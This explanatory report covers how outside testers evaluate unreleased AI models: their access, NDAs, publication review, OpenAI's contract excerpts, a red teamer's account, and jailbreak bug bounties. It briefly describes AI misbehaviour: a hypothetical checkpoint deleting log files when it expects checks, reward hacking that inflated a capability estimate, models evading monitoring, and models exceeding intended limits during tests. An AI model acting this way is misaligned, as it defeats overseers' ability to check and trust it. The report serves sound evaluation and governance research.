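# What outside testers of unreleased AI models must report and keep confidential

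## Who tests AI models before release, and what duties they take on

Before releasing a new model, companies that build large AI models usually give access to some people and organisations they do not employ. These outside testers measure what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards, or use it for their own work. In return they accept terms, which may require them to report their findings to the developer, keep what they learn secret, show the developer any text before publishing it, and say so if a test goes wrong.

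The developer's duties to the public and regulators, some of which come from law, are separate from the tester's duties. A tester can do everything its contract requires without the public learning anything.

### One model from early checkpoint to launch

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training and adjusting it. Testers often work on a checkpoint that differs from the released version.

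METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. An appendix to METR's report gives unusually exact dates for the process. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day, METR gained access to the model's reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model any incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November, answered the most critical questions on 10 November, and told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November, it warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from some results on the early checkpoint, everything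 METR published dates from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the public version on 19 November.

A worrying result from the first few days would have reached OpenAI while it was still choosing which version to ship. After 11 November, OpenAI had settled on the model, apart from the bug, and a finding could realistically affect only the safeguards, the decision to launch at all, or the wording of the system card. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats such cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy a system.

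Some testers start much earlier. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that collects dates from public documents, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. For GPT-4o, testers had snapshots from early March 2024, some ten weeks before launch, and continued testing for weeks after it. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI credits part of the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) to "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", so by its account outside testers' findings led to fixes.

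A drawback of early testing is that the model may change before release, so the published findings may describe a slightly different model from the one readers can use. METR (2026) wrote up its observations on an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they came out with the launch on 9 November. However, a gap of nearly seven weeks also gives a developer time to act on a finding.

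### Who gets access

Evaluators, such as METR, are organisations that apply their own methods. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model schemes against its users or developers, and SecureBio tests models for biological knowledge that someone could misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says outside assessors can confirm that in-house tests support the company's conclusions, examine the same safety claims by different methods, and supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. OpenAI divides outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of methodology, and probing by subject experts.

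Government institutes also test models before release, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They have sometimes seen more than private evaluators do, but their access is no more guaranteed than anyone else's. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this had caused some concern inside the British government.

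Individuals also test models. Red teamers try to make a model misbehave, and many are subject experts, such as biologists or security specialists, who can tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous. Participants in bug bounties look for flaws of a specified kind, and the developer pays for those it accepts. Outside testers can still have ties to the developer. The Microsoft AI Red Team tested GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, and Microsoft, as miclchen points out, is OpenAI's largest investor.

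Artists, benchmark makers and business partners make up the last group. They get early access to make something with the model, score it, or build it into a product, rather than to test its safety. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions both kinds of tester, all of whom had the model before the public did. Anthropic names METR and another firm, Frontier Design, as external evaluators. A few lines later, it promotes the model by reporting that an unnamed early tester finished a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day.

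Business partners can also get early access at a government's request. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it had previewed the models' capabilities to the US government and then, at officials' request, first gave access to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with them.

### Four duties

Testers must report their findings to the developer so that the company can use them, but this duty does not require anyone to tell the public. METR's preliminary report of 14 November is an example of reporting to a developer, and a red teamer might do the same through a form or a chat message.

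Confidentiality usually rests on a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the tester to share specified information with others. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with or when the test takes place. Staff also learn not to confirm that they *lack* access to a model, since a listener could then work out by elimination which models they do have. METR also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge.

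An embargo is narrower than an NDA because it only bars the tester from publishing before a set time, usually the launch. An NDA may bind the tester long after that.

In publication review, the developer reads the tester's text before it is published. The developer's control over the text varies a lot. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off on the final text, which went into Anthropic's system card. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's own post.

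Review often leads to redaction, the removal of information from a text before others see it. Sato, a METR staff member, listed some of the cuts from the organisation's GPT-5 report, including details of METR's questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these cuts affected the conclusions or the tone. Outsiders can't check that, but readers usually learn less than this about what was removed. A developer's own report may also be redacted. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version so that it could judge parts of the argument that the public could not read.

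Incident notification is the duty to tell the developer, affected people or the authorities that a test caused or could have caused harm. An incident is an event, unlike a finding, which describes what the model can do or tends to do. Incidents may involve people who never agreed to take part in a test.

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a chemist to probe an unreleased model. Her contract requires her to report every dangerous answer to the developer, and an NDA forbids her to tell anyone else. The contract has no review clause, so once the model is public, she may write about anything a customer could find out without showing the developer first. It also has no incident clause. If the model, acting as her agent, emails a real order to a chemical supplier, she must tell the developer, because the model's behaviour is a finding. But the contract does not require her to warn the supplier,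 and the NDA may forbid it.

### Why each side wants terms

Developers worry first about trade secrets. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A separate worry is that a full record of a safety test may contain working ways around the safeguards or facts about specific pathogens, which would do harm in the wrong hands regardless of who owned the information. Developers also want to keep launch dates confidential for commercial reasons.

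Testers can also be attacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, which it summarises in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer about to hand over an unreleased model still has good reason to ask how the tester will store it.

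Testers mostly need the public to believe their reports and learn from them, and secrecy and developer review can undermine both. In a footnote to its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check such reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for leaks and not interfere with conclusions about risk, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The informal understanding held in this case, but readers can't tell from a published report alone whether such an understanding was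 kept.

Taking money from developers could also damage an evaluator's credibility. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have supplied access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of a model). METR therefore doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it still depends on them for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, notes that access remains at the developer's discretion, so an evaluator that publishes something unwelcome may not get the next model. The paper also notes that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the third parties, which makes it hard to ask them about their terms.

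### How long testers get, and how much they see

Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. Recent evaluations have mostly been given less time.

| Model and launch | Tester | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | first access 4 weeks before launch; 3 weeks of work | miclchen |
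| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

These figures may not be typical, because the blogger's list covers only tests whose length somebody disclosed. The blogger compiled it with an AI model's help and spot-checked it. Testers with a week of access may also have spent less than a week testing. The short windows still affected testing. Apollo Research, for example, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and declined to give any formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

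Charnock and colleagues separate three things often grouped together as "access": what the tester can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the test lasts. They distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as next-word probabilities, and lets the tester train the model further on their own data. This training can bring out abilities that the model normally hides or refuses to use, so it gives a better idea of the worst case. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter all of the model's internal workings, which can expose behaviour that prompting could not reveal.

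From these they build three access levels, which they match to the standards named in the EU Code:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | at least 20 business days | "best practice" |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | at least 20 business days | "state of the art" |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | more than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

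The matching is their own interpretation of a code that leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. They worked from public information, so they may have missed better private arrangements. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, but they still thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" with secure interfaces and NDAs.

Even the lowest level calls for 20 business days, twice what METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR was fairly well informed in that case, with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on these and on its knowledge of earlier models, and ran a few tests of its own. Charnock and colleagues accept that richer information can partly make up for a short test. It also makes the evidence depend more on the developer's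 word. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that it had assumed OpenAI's assurances were true and had not verified them.

Outside testers may lack the tasks or access they need to assess a model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with only a little extra information from Anthropic, and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. To do so from testing alone, METR would have needed harder tasks, which it had not yet built. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that same month, METR (2026) argued that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

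## OpenAI's published contract terms for outside testing organisations

The public seldom sees the contracts behind pre-release tests. OpenAI published three passages from its agreements with testing organisations on 19 November 2025, the day METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The passages, which OpenAI calls "illustrative excerpts", are in an appendix to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

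The three published passages appear to come from at least two templates. Two of them, a publication clause and a confidentiality clause, call the tester "Supplier", a word a company might use for anyone it buys services from. The third uses "Disclosing Party", "Receiving Party" and "Researcher", and lists exceptions to "the foregoing", a set of duties that OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI has not said which testers signed which text, or whether anyone signed both, so reading the three as a single contract would be risky.

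### What a tester may publish, and what is confidential

The publication clause covers the tester's "work product", roughly whatever the tester creates or discovers on the job. The tester may use it for research, academic publication, science or teaching, but not commercially, so a firm that sells security testing could not put its findings in a sales brochure. The tester also may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. Before publishing or disclosing anything, the tester must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval, even if the text contains nothing confidential.

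Ownership of the tester's work product seems to vary. The tester either "retains" the right to use it or gets that right through a licence back from OpenAI, which suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns the work from the start.

In the publication clause, confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product from using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition includes "versions and snapshots thereof", so it covers checkpoints that OpenAI never releases.

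The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers whatever a tester learns during the work about OpenAI's business, products, customers or research, all of the tester's own work product, whichever model it came from, and the terms of the agreement itself. Without permission, a tester could not show readers the contract wording that required it to leave something out of its report.

The tester must hold all this "in strict confidence" and may use it only to perform services for OpenAI. If a tester learns that an OpenAI checkpoint handles a certain kind of question badly, the clause seems to bar the tester from trying that kind of question on a competitor's model, unless another part of the contract allows it.

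If one contract contains both Supplier clauses, the tester needs OpenAI's written permission to publish any work product. This is because the research licence only allows the tester to publish work product that discloses nothing confidential, and all work product is confidential.

### Exceptions, the two-year limit and disclosure required by law

The confidentiality clause and the separate exceptions clause both let a tester share information that became public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. The exceptions clause also covers information developed independently by the tester's staff who had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. The tester must be able to document that the information falls into one of these categories.

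Two further exceptions appear only in the exceptions clause. The duty of confidence ends two years after information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may also include information in a noncommercial or academic publication if OpenAI approved it in writing, or if it came from a version of OpenAI's technology that the general public can use. OpenAI explicitly excludes results from any other version.

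The exceptions clause also lets a tester disclose what a law or court order requires. The tester must make "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, and must let the other party take part in the proceeding. This covers only compulsory disclosure, and nothing in the excerpts permits a tester to warn a regulator on its own initiative. The confidentiality clause, as printed, does not mention legally required disclosure, though the full contract may, and a private agreement would not excuse a tester from obeying a court.

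### A fault in a checkpoint that never ships

Suppose OpenAI gives a testing firm checkpoint A on 1 March. On 10 March the firm finds that the model deletes log files when there are signs that someone will check them. OpenAI keeps training, and on 1 April it releases checkpoint B. The table shows what the firm may publish under each excerpt taken alone.

| Excerpt | Before launch | At the launch of B | Two years later |
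| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication clause | Only what OpenAI approves in writing | The finding on A still needs approval; a fresh, independent test of B probably does not | No change, because A never became public |
| Confidentiality clause | Nothing, unless OpenAI permits it | Only what has become public through no fault of the firm | No change, because the clause has no time limit |
| Exceptions clause | Only what OpenAI approves in writing | Noncommercial research on B, but not results from A | The finding on A, unless it is a trade secret |

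On 1 April the firm could test B as any customer could. OpenAI seems to accept this, since in 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently. The contract is less clear. The firm knows where to look only because it worked on A, and the confidentiality clause lets it use that knowledge only for its work for OpenAI. On a strict reading, the new test might itself be a breach. A cautious firm could give the job to staff who never worked on A, which would at least fit the exception for independent work.

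If B has the same fault, the firm can probably tell the public so. It can't add that it found the fault three weeks before launch, because that comes from the work on A. Even if OpenAI described the fault in its system card, or users found it themselves, only the fault itself would clearly have become public. Readers would probably most want to know whether OpenAI knew about the fault before it released the model, but under the excerpts that stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to make it public. If B does not have the fault, the firm needs approval to report that A did, though OpenAI might readily give it, since the report would show that the fault was gone by release.

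The two-year limit runs from the date someone discloses the information, not from launch, so it would expire on 1 March two years later at the earliest. But the firm discovered the fault itself, and it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI "disclosed" it. OpenAI could also call the material a trade secret, though that would be more plausible for A's reasoning traces than for the fact that A deleted log files. OpenAI would probably have replaced B by the time the limit expired.

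If OpenAI had released A unchanged, the finding would no longer have counted as coming from a non-public model after 1 April. However, the publication clause would still have required the firm to get approval for its text.

### What OpenAI asks testers to produce

OpenAI uses three kinds of outside assessment, and what testers hand over depends on the kind. In one of them, independent evaluation, testers make their own claim about what a model can do. Before GPT-5's release, teams tested abilities including working alone for long periods, scheming, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, some of its own results and, for certain tests, models with fewer safeguards.

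OpenAI later published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators' reports state which claim a test supports, what was tested, how much computing effort was allowed, and how the evaluators checked for distortions. One distortion is reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR first scored GPT-5.4, the model appeared able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. These recommendations do not change the terms for publishing reports.

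In expert probing, specialists test a model and record their judgments in a survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wrote the public account of their findings, which appears in its system cards.

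In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests without running their own. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains that reviewers check whether a test measures what its designers intended, but can't catch errors that emerge only when someone runs it. OpenAI used this method for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its experiments with the model, argues that testing only the released version of such a model is not enough, because determined attackers may retrain it to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm. OpenAI therefore did such retraining itself, in biology and cybersecurity. It asked outsiders to criticise the method because, by its account, few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the experiments.

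METR (2025), which took part in the review, reported that OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model that had gone through the same treatment. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they improved the search for dangerous abilities or added new tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights.

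METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted, nine by its count, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR's table shows eight adopted and one partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also gave the retrained model practice on biology protocols containing deliberate errors.

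One urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model's dangerous capability "High", the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI only partly met it, answering that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had meanwhile concluded that even strong retraining did not bring gpt-oss-120b up to High.

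METR's account of the review needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI asked for one cut. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed the passage and said in a footnote that it had done so and that its conclusions had not changed. The cut was small, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met. A draft paper is neither a model nor a model's output, so OpenAI evidently applies confidentiality well beyond non-public models.

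### Payment

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but listed Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular only as having no governance ties. OpenAI also gives free model use to any assessor that needs it for testing, and does not count this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it also pays evaluators, regardless of their conclusions.

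Under the rule, a tester keeps its fee even if it reports unwelcome findings, though a firm that depends on such contracts may still worry about not being hired again.

### How other developers' terms compare

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to select from a list all the publication arrangements that had applied to their outside evaluators, and OpenAI selected four. Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, and could publish about the pre-release period after review. OpenAI might also publish excerpts from an evaluator's report, or write its own summary of the findings and show it to the evaluator beforehand. The excerpts would be "mutually agreed upon or written, with OpenAI having the final say" over what went into a system card, so an evaluator could object to how the card presented its work but couldn't insist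 on a change.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave more generous answers. It also selected the option allowing testers to publish freely after release, and it was the only one of the three companies to select a prior commitment to reproduce an independently written report, without redactions, in its model card. However, it declined to name any evaluators. When asked about tests it had already commissioned, it wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with certain organisations, so it is unclear whether these terms had applied to anyone. In the 2026 survey, the company, by then called Z.ai, said it had commissioned no outside pre-release testing. xAI had given the same answer in 2025 and so skipped the question on publication.

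In its 2026 answers, OpenAI kept the approval requirement for pre-release results and its final say over system cards. It added "Findings remain internal" to its selections, explaining that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer not to make their full findings public. Google DeepMind, answering for Gemini 3.1 Pro, selected only the option of summarising evaluators' findings itself, and it also has the final say over its model cards. No company committed in its 2026 answers to printing an independent report unredacted.

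Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published contract wording comparable to OpenAI's excerpts. Stanford researchers who score AI companies on transparency give a point to companies that name their pre-release evaluators and disclose the terms of their work and any payments. OpenAI scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, because it had disclosed neither terms nor payments. Anthropic also scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, because it had named many of its testers for Claude Opus 4 but had not disclosed their terms. Both reports include the same invented example of a full answer, in which METR must show its results to the developer but decides whether to release them and what they contain. Under such terms, a developer could review a report without having the power to approve it.

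In 2026, Anthropic relaxed its secrecy terms for organisations using Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, according to Gizmodo, which was relaying a Wall Street Journal report. These organisations were using the model rather than assessing it, but secrecy terms in a model tester's contract could prevent the same kind of warning.

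### Does approval amount to a veto?

OpenAI says it requires review to protect confidential information and to make sure the facts are right. Both reasons are sensible, since METR has accepted checks for leaks and a tester with two weeks' access may well misunderstand something about a model.

The publication clause gives OpenAI more power than those reasons require. As printed, it doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, set a deadline for an answer or require an explanation. OpenAI could reject a report because it was embarrassing, or take so long to reply that the report missed the launch. The Canadian government takes nearly the opposite starting point in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, whereas OpenAI's excerpts require secrecy unless OpenAI permits publication.

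Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has used this power sparingly. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review, and METR (2026) later published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same right of approval. But OpenAI approved all of these reports. A tester whose report was blocked might be unable to say so, because the confidentiality clause covers both the report and the terms of the contract. Nobody has published a count of refusals. The approval clause would still serve both of its stated purposes if it limited cuts to confidential material, gave OpenAI a fixed number of days to respond, and let testers disclose that cuts had been made.

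In August 2026, after its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside organisations, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover internet access, monitoring, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The excerpts from November 2025 contain no duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not mention publication rights in the announcement.

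## Individual red teamers, early-access researchers and bug bounties

Individuals who test new models usually accept terms the developer has already written, and these terms have varied widely. Some of GPT-4's early testers could not reveal that their programme existed. Two years later, OpenAI gave safety researchers early access to a model without requiring them to report anything. Bug bounty participants must report what they find to be paid, and may not be allowed to tell anyone else about it afterwards.

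### The GPT-4 red team

At least some of the people who tried GPT-4 before its launch signed an NDA that covered the existence of the programme. One of them later recalled that the group had perhaps five to ten researchers and that OpenAI was anxious to keep GPT-4 itself secret. Until OpenAI released them from the agreement, these testers could hardly ask colleagues for advice, because asking would have revealed the programme.

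Nathan Labenz gives the fullest account by a participant in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay published in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Labenz's company was an OpenAI customer and received a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022. He asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, and it let him join the red team. He remembers about 30 members, so this may not have been the group with the secret programme. He estimates that only half of them took an active part, and says OpenAI gave them little guidance and no launch date. Labenz worked on it unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week.

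Labenz reported what he found to OpenAI's staff. The first version attempted any request, however harmful. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but it failed one of his bluntest tests. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4, but that the company did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. He asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, and what OpenAI would do if it could not control later models. Staff would not discuss either question.

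Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested he speak to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, a fellow red teamer he had confided in told OpenAI, and staff removed Labenz from the red team on a video call because he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". When the board member looked into it, staff told her Labenz was not to be trusted. She thanked Labenz and said she would deal with it internally.

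This is Labenz's own recollection, about a year after the events, and OpenAI does not appear to have responded to it publicly. Even by his account, it is unclear why he was removed. Board members oversee the company, so taking a concern to one of them is hardly a leak. But Labenz had also discussed GPT-4 with friends who had no role at OpenAI, and if he had signed an NDA like the one described above, he had probably broken it. He doesn't seem to have known of any approved way to take a concern past the staff who ran the red team. With one, he would not have had to choose between dropping the matter and asking outsiders where to take it.

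Labenz considered approaching a journalist or a member of Congress, then decided to wait. He later said he had stayed silent for so long because he did not want to popularise criminal uses of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. The second reason would apply to many testers who had not signed an NDA. ChatGPT came out weeks after his removal, running on a weaker model than the one he had tested. He thought its safeguards were far better than those he had tested, and he gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

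Other GPT-4 red teamers spoke to the press within weeks of the launch. The Financial Times (2023) quoted one who had tried hard, without success, to get the model to argue for conversion therapy. Another, the AI safety expert Dan Hendrycks, criticised plug-ins, a new feature that let the chatbot act through other companies' services. So at least some testers could by then describe their work and criticise the product. Neither remark was about how OpenAI responded to warnings before launch, which was the question Labenz had raised.

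### Early access with no duty to report

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, including o3-mini. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI suggested that they build new evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm without further safeguards. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming.

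OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) are only a few paragraphs long. They did not require participants to give OpenAI feedback, and they let OpenAI use any feedback it received without restriction. A researcher who discovered a dangerous ability before launch therefore had no duty under these terms to report it. OpenAI reserved the right to review participants' prompts and the model's answers, so it might have found the evidence anyway. But the stated purpose of that review was to enforce the terms, and nothing required OpenAI to look for such evidence.

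The early-access terms also contain no NDA or publication review. As written, they left researchers freer to speak than the contracts OpenAI offers to testing organisations, although OpenAI's general business terms still applied and may have limited what participants could disclose.

The terms restricted how participants could use the model. Participants could do only safety research, could not share their access, and could lose it without notice. They also could not train a model on the outputs or try to extract OpenAI's technology. These last two rules protected OpenAI from imitators but also ruled out some legitimate research. For example, a researcher could not train a small model on the larger model's answers to teach it to spot bad answers. The rules would also have barred Nicholas Carlini's study of how outsiders can steal part of a commercial language model, which the Google DeepMind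 researcher described at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

Leaving feedback optional makes sense for a programme meant to support research, because a good new evaluation may take longer to build than the time left before launch. It also means that early access alone is no evidence that anyone tested the model or told OpenAI the results.

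### What bug bounties pay for

Bounties for AI safeguards mostly reward "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful topics. An Anthropic announcement from August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, made this testable by requiring the jailbreak to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

| Bounty | What participants tested | What earned the full reward | Top reward |
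| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Safeguards not yet in public use | A new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, such as weapons or cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated safeguards, not yet in public use, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak; the focus was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex | The first prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
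| OpenAI, July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6, then later models | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

A fixed list of questions saves the developer from arguing over every odd answer, which had been a problem. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that companies often received reports of tricks too narrow to matter much. But in the 183-person bounty that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a jailbreak counted only if it drew detailed answers to all ten questions. Getting nine answers would not have counted as a universal jailbreak, even though someone planning an attack may need only one answer. The prototype safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attempts, although they also refused too many harmless requests. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its own discretion.

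Anthropic's two bounties tested safeguards before the public relied on them, so a finding could still change what the company deployed. The second ended on 18 May 2025. Four days later, participants moved to a new bounty covering Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

OpenAI's bounties seem to open too late for participants to test models before release. Applications for OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened on 25 August, when GPT-5 was already public. OpenAI (2026) announced the bounty for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, which Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives as the model's release date. That bounty is now a standing private programme that will cover later models. OpenAI has not said whether participants will get access to any of those models before launch.

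Both companies choose who takes part. OpenAI asked applicants to the GPT-5 bounty for their affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Anthropic said it kept its bounties invite-only so it could give participants timely feedback.

### Who judges a submission, and what the finder may say

The developer decides whether a submission succeeds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that participants cannot see the marking scheme. They point out that a company that advertises its models' resistance to red teaming has a reason to mark findings down. Both are testers who would gain from looser rules. Rich Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. They don't show that either company has marked a submission unfairly,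 and the NDAs would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

These NDAs are broad. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of Anthropic's programme, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

OpenAI's terms for bounty participants look stricter than one of its published clauses for testing organisations, which lets researchers include results from a publicly available version of a model in noncommercial work. GPT-5.5 was public during its bounty, but participants apparently couldn't publish findings about it, unless the full NDA contains an exception that OpenAI's summary omits. Someone who found a jailbreak without joining the bounty would not have signed the NDA, but would give up any chance of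 the reward and might have broken OpenAI's usage policies by looking for the jailbreak.

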